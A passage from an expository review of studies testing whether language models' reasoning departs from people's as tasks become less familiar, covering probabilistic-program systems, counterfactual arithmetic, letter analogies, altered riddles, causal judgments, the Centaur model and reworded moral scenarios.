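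The MSA also failed to match the spread of people's answers. People's answers tended to cluster around a few values, while the MSA's were spread more smoothly and showed more uncertainty. Llama's answers also clustered, but often around different values from people's. Wong and colleagues suggest that combining the two approaches more closely might reproduce both the clusters and their positions.

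### Parse-and-Solve

An earlier system, Parse-and-Solve, divided the work in a similar way. Collins and colleagues introduced it in the second part of their 2022 study. It translates a planning problem into code, then passes the code to a program that searches for a solution. The translator was Codex, a version of GPT-3 trained further on computer code. Given a few examples, Codex rewrote each problem in PDDL, a formal language for planning. For instance, the goal of having a bowl on top of a plate becomes a short statement that the first object is on the second.

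Collins and colleagues tested it on 100 goals that involved stacking objects on a table. Each goal started with one common household object. A harder version added one unusual object, and the hardest added four. These additions require the planner to use more objects, whereas the bans in the first part of the study forbade the obvious ones. The researchers chose additions because they could check a stack automatically in a simulated world, but banning soap would require simulating every other way to clean a dish.

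Parse-and-Solve solved significantly more problems than GPT-Neo, a language model that wrote its plans directly in words, and GPT-Neo solved none of the hardest ones. But the researchers found no significant interaction between system and difficulty, so they couldn't show that GPT-Neo's performance declined faster than Parse-and-Solve's as problems got harder.

They offer two explanations. One is a floor effect, since GPT-Neo had already reached zero. The other is that Codex made more translation errors as the goals became more complicated. The second explanation fits what later happened with the MSA. A search program processes an otter-shaped teapot the same way as a cup, so strange objects alone don't make it fail, but it can't correct a bad translation.

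The test provides little evidence about the gap between models and people, because no people attempted the problems. It also compares two different language models, and Codex might have planned better than GPT-Neo even without the search program. Having Codex write some plans directly would have shown how much the search program added. Stacks with more objects also take more moves, so the plans got longer as the problems got stranger.

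*From Word Models to World Models* (2023) then had language models translate sentences into probabilistic programs. These sentences stated the structure the program needed. The MSA's main addition was retrieving what the text leaves out, and several of its problems arise in that retrieval.

### Training a model on the programs' answers

If programs give more human-like answers, a language model might learn to give those answers without running a program. Zhang, Jagadish and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Using Probabilistic Programs to Train Inductive Reasoning in Large Language Models*, with a method called Program-based Posterior Training. A language model invents scenarios and, much as the MSA does, writes a program for each one. A smaller model then trains on the programs' answers. The dataset contains 14,912 scenarios about sports, healthcare and other subjects, with 59,633 questions.

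The smaller model learns the whole distribution of answers, with this loss function:

L = −Σₖ pₖ log p̂ₖ

Here pₖ is the probability the program gives to answer k, a whole number from 0 to 100, and p̂ₖ is the probability the model gives to it. The loss is lowest when the two match for every answer. Suppose a program gives a 60% chance to 30 and a 40% chance to 70. Training on the full distribution teaches the model to split its answers the same way, while training on the average would teach it to answer 46, which the program never does.

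Training raised Llama-3-8B's R² with people from 0.509 to 0.775 on sports stories with patterns of results that were absent from the training data. The MSA's programs scored about the same, at 0.769, although the trained model had roughly a ninth as many parameters as the MSA's Llama and ran no program when it answered.

So a model may not need an explicit program when it answers. The result also weakens one argument for the hypothesis about people, because a good fit can't show that people run anything like a program if a model that runs no program can match them as well as one that does. The trained model may have developed an internal equivalent of the program, or it may have learned shortcuts that give similar answers on this kind of story.

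One small experiment suggests that the trained model learned more than a shortcut. Zhang and colleagues edited a story one step at a time, by reversing a result or swapping two players, to make eight versions in which a player called Jamal looked steadily stronger. Both the original model and the trained model raised their estimates of Jamal's strength. The original model's estimates largely leveled off toward the end, while the trained model's kept rising by one or two points per step and stayed closer to the program's.

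Other results suggest that the model partly learned to be less overconfident. On Winogrande, a multiple-choice test of common sense unrelated to sports tournaments, the average gap between Llama's confidence and its accuracy fell from 0.289 to 0.094. Training on averages reduced it only to 0.221. Accuracy rose from 54.5% to 58.1%. A model that is less confident in its first guess might also overreact less to a surprising defeat, even if it doesn't represent the tournament in any detail.

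The method succeeded by making a type of problem familiar. Thousands of the training stories were about sports and had the same kinds of questions as the test stories. The test stories had new patterns of results, but these combined features such as a player who wins all but one match or teammates who always play together. The R² of 0.775 is an overall figure, so it doesn't measure whether the trained model's fit declines as stories become stranger. It does show that Llama's poor fit on these stories wasn't a fixed limitation of language models.

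Zhang and colleagues also tested the sports-trained model on healthcare scenarios, where its answers were closer to the programs' than the original model's were. This is a useful sign of transfer, but the healthcare scenarios share much of their structure with the sports ones. In one, a group of patients "responded better" than another group in each of three episodes, which is essentially the structure of a tournament. The test also measured distance from the programs' answers and included no human judgments.

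The programs' answers aren't always sensible. In one of the less formulaic scenarios, Tariq and Leo win a comfortable pickleball match on a calm, cool morning. Late in the day, after hours of heat, they lose narrowly to Sarah and Maya in a strong wind. The program gives Tariq and Leo a 0% chance of winning a rematch comfortably on another calm, cool morning. It also rates Leo's tiredness in the late match at 23 out of 100, although he had been dragging his feet at midday. Most people would probably disagree with both answers. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the training depends on the quality of the programs and recommend that people check them more.

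Examples like this also complicate the comparison with Gemini 3.1 Pro, because a model can be penalized for a good answer when the program is wrong. Gemini 3.1 Pro is much stronger than the original Llama-3-8B, but its answers were further from the programs' answers.

### Programs for physical scenes

Short programs can model sports tournaments because they need only a few numbers for each athlete. Physical scenes are harder to model because a program has to track where things are and how they move. *Modeling Generalizable Physical Reasoning as Language-Guided Synthesis of Probabilistic Simulation Programs* introduces PRISM, a system that writes a program for each question about a scene. The programs combine ready-made functions for perceiving, editing and simulating scenes. To judge how much one block supports a tower, for example, a program could remove the block and simulate what falls.

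PRISM accounted for people's judgments in four kinds of physical scenario just as well as earlier models written specifically for each kind. It also did better than vision-language models, which take pictures as well as text. This makes it less likely that the MSA's success was limited to sports.

But the four scenarios drew on earlier research, so they aren't arranged from familiar to unfamiliar. The programs also rely heavily on ready-made functions, such as a physics simulator that already makes unsupported blocks fall. The vision-language models have no simulator, so the comparison shows the combined value of the ready-made functions and writing a new program for each question, not the value of writing the programs alone.

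### Asking a model to follow a reasoning structure

An easier way to add structure is to describe it in the prompt. In *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs*, Li, Kargupta and colleagues (2025) listed 28 components of thinking, such as checking a step, breaking a problem into parts and working backward from a goal. They used GPT-4.1 to label these components in about 192,000 written solutions from 18 models and in 1,346 recordings of people thinking aloud. For a direct comparison, people and 15 of the models worked on the same 30 problems.

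The models used nearly every component of reasoning that people used, but they controlled their reasoning differently. As problems became less structured, people talked more about their goals and the limits of their own knowledge, while models wrote less about both. On a scale from 0 to 2, goal management rose by 0.09 for people and fell by 0.39 for models. This widening gap is in the process of reasoning rather than the answers, and people talking aloud may leave out steps they take without noticing.

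An ill-structured problem can be familiar. Li and colleagues call a problem ill-structured if its goals are unclear and it has several possible solutions. Their examples of dilemmas include abortion policy and the redistribution of wealth, which must be among the most discussed subjects in any model's training text.

To find out whether structure helps, Li and colleagues identified the sequence of components most associated with success on each type of problem. They used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to turn each sequence into instructions, which they placed before the problem. For a dilemma, the model had to identify the values in conflict, list ways to resolve the conflict, and then trace the consequences of each. They tested 15 models on 50 problems of each type.

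| Change in accuracy (percentage points) | Weakest five models | Middle five | Strongest five | All 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ill-structured problems | +0.8 | +2.7 | +9.7 | +4.4 |
| Dilemmas | +3.2 | +8.0 | +18.8 | +10.0 |
| Case analysis | +5.6 | +3.6 | +8.4 | +5.9 |
| Design | −6.4 | −3.6 | +2.0 | −2.7 |

Prompting with a structure therefore helped on ill-structured problems, mostly for the stronger models and mostly on dilemmas. On average, it didn't help on design problems. Across all types of problem, including well-structured ones, it lowered the weakest models' scores by 3.6 points, perhaps because following the instructions made it harder for them to solve the problem.

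The gain on dilemmas is hard to interpret because dilemmas have no correct answers. GPT-4.1 graded each response by comparing it with a reference answer from Claude Sonnet 4.5, which also wrote the instructions. Following those instructions could make a response more like Claude's without making it better. No one compared the responses with people's, so the increase in accuracy doesn't show a closer fit to human judgments.

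The study's first version is still in circulation and gives a different impression from the revised one. The Decoder reported from the first version, which included only 54 human recordings, that accuracy rose by up to 60% in some cases and that people used more abstraction than models. In the revised version, abstraction is more common in the models' solutions than in people's.

### Structure, computation or examples?

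Each of these systems adds several things at once, so an improvement doesn't show that structure was responsible.

| System | Extra computation when answering | Help from researchers | Compared with people? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSA | Eight background drafts, then thousands of runs of the program | Worked examples and code for time | Yes |
| Parse-and-Solve | Search for a plan | Examples pairing text with code | No |
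| Program-based Posterior Training | None | Example scenarios and programs, used to create the training data | Yes |
| PRISM | Physical simulation | Functions for perceiving, editing and simulating | Yes |
| Reasoning structure in the prompt | A longer prompt and possibly a longer response | A method for finding successful sequences | No |

Llama still did worse than the MSA overall when it used a chain of thought, but this comparison only partly controls for extra computation. Llama wrote one chain of thought, whereas the MSA drafted eight background descriptions and chose one. A fairer control would let Llama write eight chains of thought and keep the best.

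The hand-written programs give better evidence that explicit structure helps. They also matched people more closely than Llama did on tug-of-war and canoe racing, and no language model helped draft them, so the closer match must have come from the calculation or the assumptions that the researchers built into it.

The MSA may also have picked up those assumptions from its examples. When it wrote a program for tug-of-war, its prompt included the researchers' program for canoe racing, which combines strength and effort in almost the same way. Its prompt for canoe racing included the tug-of-war program. None of its examples was that similar to biathlon, and there the MSA had no lead over Llama. The lack of a similar example may not be the reason, though, because the researchers' own biathlon program, which didn't depend on examples, did no better than Llama either.

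Program-based Posterior Training removes two of the candidate explanations, because the trained model sees no worked examples and does no extra computation when it answers. Both were still involved earlier, since the method's prompts for writing programs follow the MSA's and it ran tens of thousands of calculations in advance. Any training on thousands of similar questions might also have improved the fit. To check this, Zhang and colleagues trained another copy of Llama on answers that Gemini gave directly, without programs. They compared this copy's answers with the programs' answers, but reported R² with people's answers only for the original Llama, the program-trained Llama and the MSA. The R² for the Gemini-trained copy would show how much of the improvement from 0.509 to 0.775 depends on programs.

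Structure added through a prompt needs a different control. Giving the model the same steps in a random order would test whether their order matters or whether any advice to slow down would work as well.

None of these comparisons tests whether structure stops the gap from growing as scenarios become less familiar. The comparison suggested earlier, of the nine sports stories with and without their added events, could do so if it included four versions of the same model:

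1. The model alone.
2. The model with the MSA's worked examples, answering directly.
3. The model with the examples and the MSA's chosen background description and graph, still answering directly.
4. The full MSA, which also writes and runs the program.

If the event makes the first version's answers diverge from people's but not the second's, the examples are responsible. If the third version is the first whose answers stay close to people's, the useful step is deciding what matters before answering. Running a program would explain the improvement only if the fourth version's answers stay close to people's and the third's don't.

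## Testing the pattern with changed rules and unfamiliar content

Other researchers have looked for the same pattern in tasks besides plans and sports stories. They changed one rule of a task that models handle well, or replaced its familiar content with something strange. Most of these studies measure accuracy rather than fit to human judgments, and some have no human participants. But one gave the same puzzles to people and models at three levels of familiarity, which the work on sports stories did not do.

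### Arithmetic in base 9

27 + 62 is 89 in ordinary base 10 but 100 in base 9. In base 9, the right-hand column adds up to nine, so we write 0 and carry 1. The carried 1 brings the left-hand column to nine as well, so we write 0 and carry 1 again. The procedure is the same as in base 10, except that a column carries at nine instead of ten.

*Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) compared 11 tasks with versions that changed a rule people normally assume and kept the rest of the task the same. In one task, a version of the programming language Python numbered the items in a list from 1 instead of 0. In another, the knights and bishops swapped places at the start of a chess game.

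GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude and PaLM-2 nearly always did worse under the changed rules, though usually better than chance. In arithmetic, accuracy sometimes fell from almost perfect to almost zero. The researchers checked whether the models had understood each new rule, for example by asking which number comes next in base 9. GPT-4 usually passed these checks and still did much worse on the task, so misunderstanding the rule can't be the main reason for the drop.

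A task can be unfamiliar because it is rare or because it differs from the usual version, and the choice of number bases helps to separate the two. Bases 9 and 11 are closer to base 10, but bases 8 and 16 are more common because programmers use them. All the models did better in bases 8 and 16, so how common a base is seems to have mattered more than how close it is to base 10. Similarity did matter for guitar chords, where GPT-4's accuracy generally fell as the tuning moved further from the standard. The exception was a popular alternative tuning, on which it did best.

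This drop in accuracy is good evidence that the models depended on familiarity, but it doesn't show that their reasoning became less like people's, because Wu, Qiu and colleagues tested no people. They expect that people might also do worse if they were short of time, but could work out the answers if they had enough of it.

*Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) has the same limitation. It tested small models trained with reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for good answers. When problems stated rules that contradicted what the models had learned, accuracy fell from 74.8% to 41.2% for the larger model and from 64.2% to 36.0% for the smaller one.

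### Letter puzzles in altered alphabets

If *abcd* changes to *abce*, what should *ijkl* change to? Most people answer *ijkm*. In 2023, Webb, Holyoak and Lu reported that GPT-3 did better than the average of 57 students on most types of puzzle like this one, and concluded that it had acquired an ability to reason by analogy.

Hodel and West (2023) made the first challenge in a *Response* to that paper. They shuffled the alphabet and used bigger steps between letters, and GPT-3 did worse. They also tested people, but only to confirm that the new puzzles were reasonable.

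Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, compared 263 people with three GPT models on puzzles using alphabets with 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters out of place and others made entirely of symbols. Each puzzle given to the models had its alphabet written above it, even when it was the normal one, so unfamiliar alphabets did not make the puzzles longer.

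On the simplest puzzles, people did about equally well with every alphabet, while the models got worse as the alphabets became less familiar, especially with symbols, so the gap in accuracy widened. Across all the alphabets, people solved 75% of these puzzles, GPT-3 49%, GPT-4 45% and GPT-3.5 35%. One weakness is that the simplest symbol puzzles used only two of the six kinds of change, so the switch to symbols altered more than the alphabet.

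The pattern weakened as the puzzles got harder. Some puzzles added complications, such as reversing the order of the letters in the second string. With one complication, people's accuracy also dropped substantially on the symbol alphabets. With three, people solved only 26% of the puzzles and GPT-4 solved 20%, and the alphabet made little difference to either. This looks like a floor effect, since accuracy was already too low to fall much further.

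Lewis and Mitchell also tested number grids, in which the solver works out the pattern and fills in an empty cell. One variation moved the empty cell from its usual place in the bottom right corner, and another replaced the digits with symbols.

| Accuracy | Original grids | Empty cell moved | Symbols for digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 71.5% | 77.1% | 70.4% |
| GPT-4 | 81.0% | 47.7% | 79.2% |

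Symbols had almost no effect on GPT-4's performance in these grids, although they had hurt it badly in the letter puzzles. Moving the empty cell, a small change in layout, had a large effect, even though GPT-4 could correctly identify where the cell was. When the cell comes last, the answer continues the text, which may suit a system trained to predict the next word. So "unfamiliar" is too broad a description of what went wrong.

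### Is counting the obstacle?

*Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (Webb, Holyoak and Lu, 2024) offers another explanation. To solve a puzzle in a shuffled alphabet, you have to find a letter's position and move along one or two places. Language models are known to be poor at counting items in a list, so they might understand the analogy and still give the wrong letter.

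To test this, they let a version of GPT-4 write and run computer code, which it mostly used to look up the positions of letters. With code, its accuracy did not differ significantly from that of about 200 people, roughly half of whom solved puzzles with steps of one place and half with steps of two. Without code, GPT-4 did significantly worse than people. On one type of puzzle, the version with code got nine out of ten wrong, and in those cases it hadn't used code to measure the step between letters, which also supports the explanation.

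GPT-4's wrong answers provide some evidence about how closely its reasoning matches people's. Of the 50 errors it made with code, 23 (46%) followed a simpler rule that also explained the example, such as swapping the second and fourth letters instead of sorting the string. In Lewis and Mitchell's data, 39% of people's errors followed such a rule. The similar rates don't show that people and GPT-4 made the same mistakes on the same puzzles.

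However, Webb and colleagues told the version of GPT-4 without code to give only its answer, while the version with code was free to reason at length, so some of the improvement may have come from the reasoning. They needed a third version that could reason but not run code. They also used only shuffled alphabets, so their experiment shows that GPT-4 could match people's accuracy on unfamiliar puzzles, but it doesn't show how the gap between GPT-4 and people changes from familiar puzzles to unfamiliar ones.

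Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues (2024) ran the clearest test of whether the gap widens, in *Can large language models generalize analogy solving like children can?* They gave five simple letter puzzles to 62 adults, 42 children aged seven to nine and four of the best models of the time. All three groups then attempted puzzles with the same structure in the Greek alphabet and in an invented alphabet of keyboard symbols.

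| Accuracy | Latin alphabet | Greek alphabet | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 88% | 91% | 89% |
| Children | 62% | 66% | 67% |
| GPT-4o | 85% | 63% | 48% |
| Llama-3.1 405B | 79% | 74% | 27% |
| Claude 3.5 | 68% | 62% | 46% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 60% | 39% | 14% |

GPT-4o was 3 percentage points behind adults in the Latin alphabet, 28 behind in Greek and 41 behind with symbols. The gap between adults and each of the other models also grew at both steps. Three of the four models beat the children in the Latin alphabet and the fourth was 2 points behind them, but the children beat all four models with symbols.

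The study measures accuracy, but in this task accuracy is close to a measure of how well a model's answers match people's. *ijkm* isn't the only defensible answer, because someone could reasonably replace the last letter with *e* and answer *ijke*. Stevenson and colleagues counted an answer as correct if it was the kind people tend to prefer. A falling score therefore means that a model gave the usual human answer less often, but it doesn't show whether the model's other answers resembled people's other answers.

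They also tested the models' counting by asking which letter came one or two places before or after another. Claude 3.5 did this about equally well in all three alphabets, but its accuracy on the puzzles fell from 68% to 46%. GPT-4o could count through the Greek alphabet, but its accuracy still fell by 22 points on the Greek puzzles. Llama-3.1 405B had trouble with symbols in both tasks, as Webb and colleagues would predict. Difficulty with counting therefore seems to explain only some of the decline.

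The procedure may have made the models look worse in two ways. The models read the Greek letters as words, such as "alpha", whereas people saw the letters. The models also had room for only a very short answer, so they couldn't reason in writing first. Lewis and Mitchell likewise left chains of thought and reasoning models for later work. *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models* (2025) reports the same kind of decline for Llama-3.1 70B as the alphabet departed further from the normal one, but it doesn't show how today's models would do on these puzzles if they reasoned at length or ran code.

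### Riddles with the trick removed

Newer models have trouble with a different kind of changed problem. In a well-known riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday. The solution is that his horse is named Friday. For *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) altered 30 such riddles so that they no longer needed a trick. In the altered version of this one, the cowboy leaves on Monday, three days after Friday.

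The researchers tested nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, without extended reasoning. They also gave each of 100 people three genuine riddles and three altered ones.

| Accuracy | Genuine riddles | Altered riddles |
|---|---|---|
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% |
| Models | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| Models' lead | +34.4 points | −29.8 points |

All nine models did worse on the altered riddles, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy fell least. In about 91% of their errors on these riddles, the models treated a riddle with no trick as if it had one.

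Models scored about 34 points higher than people on the genuine riddles and about 30 points lower on the altered ones, so the gap reversed but didn't widen. A test of accuracy for an interaction between source (person or model) and novelty would still show a huge effect, because the models' lead changed by 64 points.

The models also seem to have failed because the altered riddles were too familiar rather than too strange. When Fascendini and colleagues gave the models the first 40% of each genuine riddle, the models completed as many as 43% of them almost word for word. The better the models remembered a riddle, the more often they solved the original and the less often they solved the altered version. A new question about a traveler's dates might have been easier for them. If so, models may struggle most with problems that closely resemble famous ones, and might do better again as problems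 become less familiar.

People had an advantage because each person saw a mixture of genuine and altered riddles and could notice that some had no trick. The models answered each riddle in a fresh conversation. Giving them the same six riddles in a row would show how much this mattered.

### Two causes and one effect

The studies so far have mostly scored answers as right or wrong. Dettki, Wu and Rehder (2026), in *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?*, compared models with people more directly by giving more than 20 models questions with no single correct answer, taken from an earlier experiment with 48 students. Each question describes two independent causes of one effect, in a story about the weather, the economy or society, and the answer is a probability from 0 to 100.

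This arrangement, called a collider, produces a pattern known as explaining away. A smoke alarm, for example, might go off because of smoke or because of a failing battery. If you hear the alarm and then find that the battery is failing, smoke becomes less likely. The researchers modeled such judgments with this equation:

P(effect) = 1 − (1 − b)(1 − m₁)^C₁ (1 − m₂)^C₂

C₁ and C₂ are each 1 if that cause is present and 0 if it is absent, m₁ and m₂ are the strengths of the causes, and b is the chance that something else produces the effect. Suppose smoke and a failing battery each have a 50% chance of being present, both have a strength of 0.8, and b is 0.1. Once the alarm has sounded, the probability of smoke is 89% if the battery is fine and 54% if it is failing, a difference of 35 percentage points.

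The equivalent difference in the students' answers was only about 10 points. Most models explained away much more strongly than the students did. Even when the students knew nothing about the effect, they also tended to let the presence of one cause affect their estimate of the other, although the instructions said the causes were independent. Most models didn't make this mistake.

Weak explaining away isn't necessarily a mistake. If b and both strengths are 0.5, the difference in the example shrinks from 35 points to 6, because something unmentioned could easily have set off the alarm. Dettki and colleagues found that people answered as if such hidden causes existed, while most models treated the stated causes as nearly the whole explanation. The prompts didn't specify which reading was right.

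Even so, the models' answers generally rose and fell with people's. The rank correlation reached about 0.85 for the closest models, and a chain of thought brought many of the others closer to that. The study found a difference between models and people in fairly ordinary stories.

The researchers then made the content unfamiliar by replacing the names of the causes and effects with random strings such as "u8jzPde0Ig". In other versions, they added irrelevant sentences. No people answered the new versions, so we can't tell from this study whether strange content widens the gap between models and people.

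Irrelevant text made the models' answers harder to describe with a single set of causal strengths, especially when the names were also random strings. Many models explained away less, and more of them let one cause affect their estimate of the other. Both changes moved the models toward the way people had answered the ordinary stories. Using a chain of thought largely restored the models' stronger explaining away.

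Gemini 2.5 Pro answered in nearly the same way in every version. The gap between its answers and people's could still have grown, because random names or irrelevant sentences might change how people answer.

### Believable content helps people and models

Older evidence suggests that people's reasoning does change with the content. For example, someone might argue that all roses need water and some things that need water are red, so some roses are red. The conclusion is true, but it doesn't follow, because the red things that need water might all be tulips. The flaw is easier to see if we replace "red" with "whales" and conclude that some roses are whales.

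Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022), in *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*, gave people and several models, including versions of PaLM 2 and GPT-3.5, new problems of this kind. People and models were both more accurate when the believable answer was also the logical one. Their main error was accepting invalid arguments because the conclusions were believable. On a much easier task, such as deciding what follows if puddles are bigger than seas, both were usually right, and believability had no significant effect on accuracy.

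In the hardest task, people and models saw a rule and four cards, and had to pick the two cards that could show the rule had been broken. People usually find this easier when the rule is realistic, such as a minimum age for drinking alcohol, than when it links arbitrary things. In this experiment, though, only the slowest 15% of people beat chance, and only on the realistic rules. The models were generally more accurate than people, and realistic rules helped them more, so the gap between models and people usually narrowed on the arbitrary rules. But most people were already near chance on the realistic rules, so their scores had little room to fall.

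The study mainly measures accuracy and compares how much believable content helped people and models. It also provides some evidence of fit, because on the easy task and the arguments, the problems that people found hard tended to be hard for models too, even among problems with the same kind of content. But believability is not the same as familiarity, since a strange claim can connect familiar things like roses and whales.

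These results change how we should read part of the MIT study. Wu, Qiu and colleagues found that models solved more logic problems when the premises were true in the real world, and took this as a sign that the models depended on familiar conditions. That may well be right, but people have a similar weakness.

### When the same details upset both

Studdiford and Lupyan provide the most direct evidence against the claim, because they compared people's and models' answers question by question. The coffee and stew questions described earlier come from this study. The main test had 433 questions in 11 categories, each asked in two formats. The small model gemma-4-12b generally favored the right answer more strongly in the combinations of category and format that people found easier (r = 0.89). In 15 of the 22 combinations, the model predicted individual participants' answers about as well as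 other participants did.

When people in a second group saw questions they had previously got wrong, they were much more likely to get them wrong again, and they often defended their answers. People's mistakes therefore weren't just lapses of attention, and being misled by the same detail is a real similarity between people and models.

One comparison comes close to testing familiarity. Some questions say that a city is north of Ali and ask where it is after Ali turns around, while others ask the same about a painting. The answer is "north" in both cases, but people rarely use compass directions for a painting in a room. People were right 64% of the time about distant places such as cities and 58% about nearby objects such as paintings. Gemma-4-12b also moved toward the wrong answer when the object was nearby. The two results are measured on different scales, so we can't tell whether people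 or the model changed more.

The most accurate models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.2, matched people's answers less well because they avoided mistakes that people made. Even so, DeepSeek-R1 wrote longer chains of thought for questions that more people got wrong.

The study measures both accuracy and fit, but it doesn't test whether fit declines as questions become less familiar. Studdiford and Lupyan calculated how surprising each question's wording was to GPT-2, an older language model, and included this in an equation that predicts people's accuracy from the models' answers. The equation allows the link between people and models to differ between categories, but not to change with surprise. Adding an interaction between surprise and the models' answers would be a first test for that change, in 42 models at once.

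The analysis would also need to account for each question being used repeatedly. The current equation treats each pairing of the 433 questions and 42 models as a separate observation, 18,186 in all, although it uses the same 433 human scores for every model. To test a wider range of familiarity, researchers would need to ask new participants about things much less familiar than stew on a table.

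## Testing the pattern on moral judgments and on studies the model has not seen

Most people can agree on the answer to a letter puzzle, but not on how wrong it is to shut an elevator door on a neighbor or which of two slot machines someone will try next. On questions like these, researchers can only compare a model's answers with people's. Some have done so with experiments that were missing from a model's training data, and others with moral scenarios in which they changed a word or two.

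### Centaur on changed experiments

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, built a model called Centaur by further training Llama-3.1-70B, the model that Wong and colleagues used, on text records of 160 psychology experiments. The records cover about 10.7 million choices by 60,092 people. In a typical experiment, the participant chooses repeatedly between two slot machines, and the text lists each choice and what it paid.

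Centaur predicts a person's next choice from the instructions and from everything that person has done so far. Its score is the negative log-likelihood:

L = −(1/N) Σ log pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the choice the person made, and N is the number of choices. Lower scores are better. Guessing between two options scores log 2, or 0.69, and a score of 0.44 means the model typically gave the person's choice a probability of about 64%.

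The researchers first tested Centaur on experiments from its training data, using participants whose responses had been left out. They then used three experiments that differed more from the training data. The first kept the choices from a task in the training data but replaced its story about spaceships with one about magic carpets. The second added a third option to a task with two slot machines. The third used logic questions based on the Law School Admission Test (LSAT), and the training data contained no studies of logical reasoning. The table compares Centaur with the original Llama and with models that psychologists had designed for each task.

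| Test | Centaur | Llama | Psychologists' models | Centaur's lead over Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New participants | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.14 |
| New cover story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.12 |
| Third option added | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 | 0.20 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | None | 0.27 |

Centaur's advantage over Llama held up in every new experiment. The preprint *Centaur* (2024) describes six more experiments outside the training data, including moral decisions and economic games. Centaur predicted people's behavior well in these, and smaller or untrained models did so less consistently.

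We can't tell from these scores whether Centaur's distance from people grew, even though the experiments look like a series ordered by novelty. Some choices are harder than others for anyone to predict, so the scores of 1.65 on logic questions and 0.42 with three slot machines aren't evidence that the gap widened or narrowed. To compare the rows, we would need to know how predictable people's choices were in each experiment.

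The experiments may also be less new than they look. Centaur was trained on slot-machine tasks with two options and on others with more than three, so a three-option version falls between them. Centaur was also built from Llama, whose training data probably already included many LSAT questions.

### Taking away the instructions

Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, suspected that Centaur was predicting choices without making much use of what the task was. They changed the text of the four tasks on which it did best in three ways. One version left out the instructions. Another kept only the keys the person had pressed. The third contained a false instruction to always answer J.

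Centaur still predicted people better than the psychologists' models did on all four tasks when the instructions were missing or false, and on two of them when it was given only the key presses. It did significantly better with the original text in every comparison, so it was using the instructions somewhat. But much of its success seems to come from patterns in the responses, such as a person's tendency to repeat a choice or to alternate.

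The false instruction is the least convincing of the three tests. Liu and Ding expected a model that understood the instruction to always answer J. But Centaur is meant to predict what a person did, and a good predictor should disregard the instruction if the record shows that person pressing other keys. The version with only key presses is harder to dismiss.

It also affects how we should interpret the model's success with magic carpets. Someone who tends to repeat a choice that was rewarded probably does so whether the story is about carpets or spaceships. A model that had learned such habits could predict people's choices in the new experiment without understanding either story.

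All four of Liu and Ding's tasks were in Centaur's training data. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) includes one that wasn't, the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which people work out a rule for sorting cards and have to notice when it changes. A model designed for this task predicted people's choices better than Centaur did. When Centaur did the sorting itself, it kept to old rules and lost track of correct ones much more often than people do. On a slot-machine task from its training data, Centaur predicted people's choices about as well as a specialized model. These results fit the claim about familiarity, but they include only one new task, which differs from the slot-machine task in much more than whether Centaur had trained on it.

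Liu and Ding don't reject the general approach, but they recommend testing such models on more unusual material. According to Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*, Centaur's developers did not respond to questions about the critique before the article appeared.

### Predicting experiments before publication

Centaur could use each person's earlier choices. A model has less information when it must predict the result of a whole experiment from the materials alone, and it can't recall a result that nobody has published yet.

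*Large language models can predict results of social science experiments* (Ashokkumar et al., 2026) draws on 70 US survey experiments with 119,330 participants and 469 measured effects. Each effect is the difference a treatment, such as a persuasive message, made to people's average answer. The researchers asked GPT-4 to answer as various Americans would, with and without the treatment, and took the difference between its average answers as the predicted effect.

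The predictions correlated strongly with the real effects and were about as accurate as the pooled forecasts of human judges. The correlation remained high for studies that nobody had published or posted online before GPT-4's training data ended, so memory of the results can't be the main explanation. On the face of it, this is evidence against the claim that models depart further from human reasoning as scenarios become less familiar.

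Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024), in *Can large language models help predict results*, reported similar results from a single large experiment on emotions, gender and social perceptions. GPT-4's forecasts of the experiment's effects had a correlation of 0.89 with the actual effects, compared with 0.87 for the combined forecasts of 119 experts. The correlation for GPT-3.5 was only 0.07, so not all language models can forecast this well.

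However, an unpublished study may still be familiar. A model trained on hundreds of reports about vaccination messages may predict the effect of a new one well. To test the effect of familiarity, researchers would have to sort the unpublished studies by how closely they resemble earlier ones.

Ashokkumar and colleagues also examined 15 megastudies, which each test many treatments at once and together measured 606 effects. The correlations were lower for these studies but comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts, so the studies may simply be hard to predict.

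GPT-4 also overestimated the effects, by a factor of about two according to the economist Steve Bickley's commentary on the study. The correlations don't reflect this error.

### Changing a word in a moral scenario

In 2023, Dillion and colleagues reported that GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 moral scenarios correlated at 0.95 with people's. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025), Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues suspected that this agreement depended on how familiar the wording was. They rewrote 30 of the scenarios to change the meaning while keeping the words nearly the same. For example, cutting off an elder's beard "to shame him" became cutting it off "to shave him".

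They randomly assigned 374 people to rate either the original or the reworded scenarios, from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical). Four models rated both sets. People and models read the same warning that some of the behaviors might seem bizarre and that the odd words were not mistakes. The models also saw some example scenarios with ratings.

| What Person X did | People, original | People, reworded | GPT-4o-mini, original | GPT-4o-mini, reworded |
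|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut off an elder's beard to shame (shave) him | −2.94 | 0.48 | −3.90 | −3.82 |
| Closed the elevator before an elderly neighbor (mosquito) could get in | −2.36 | 1.22 | −3.47 | −3.28 |
| Set traps to kill stray cats (rats) | −2.78 | 1.24 | −3.96 | −1.59 |
| Campaigned to release wrongfully (rightfully) convicted prisoners | 2.60 | −1.35 | 3.86 | 3.81 |

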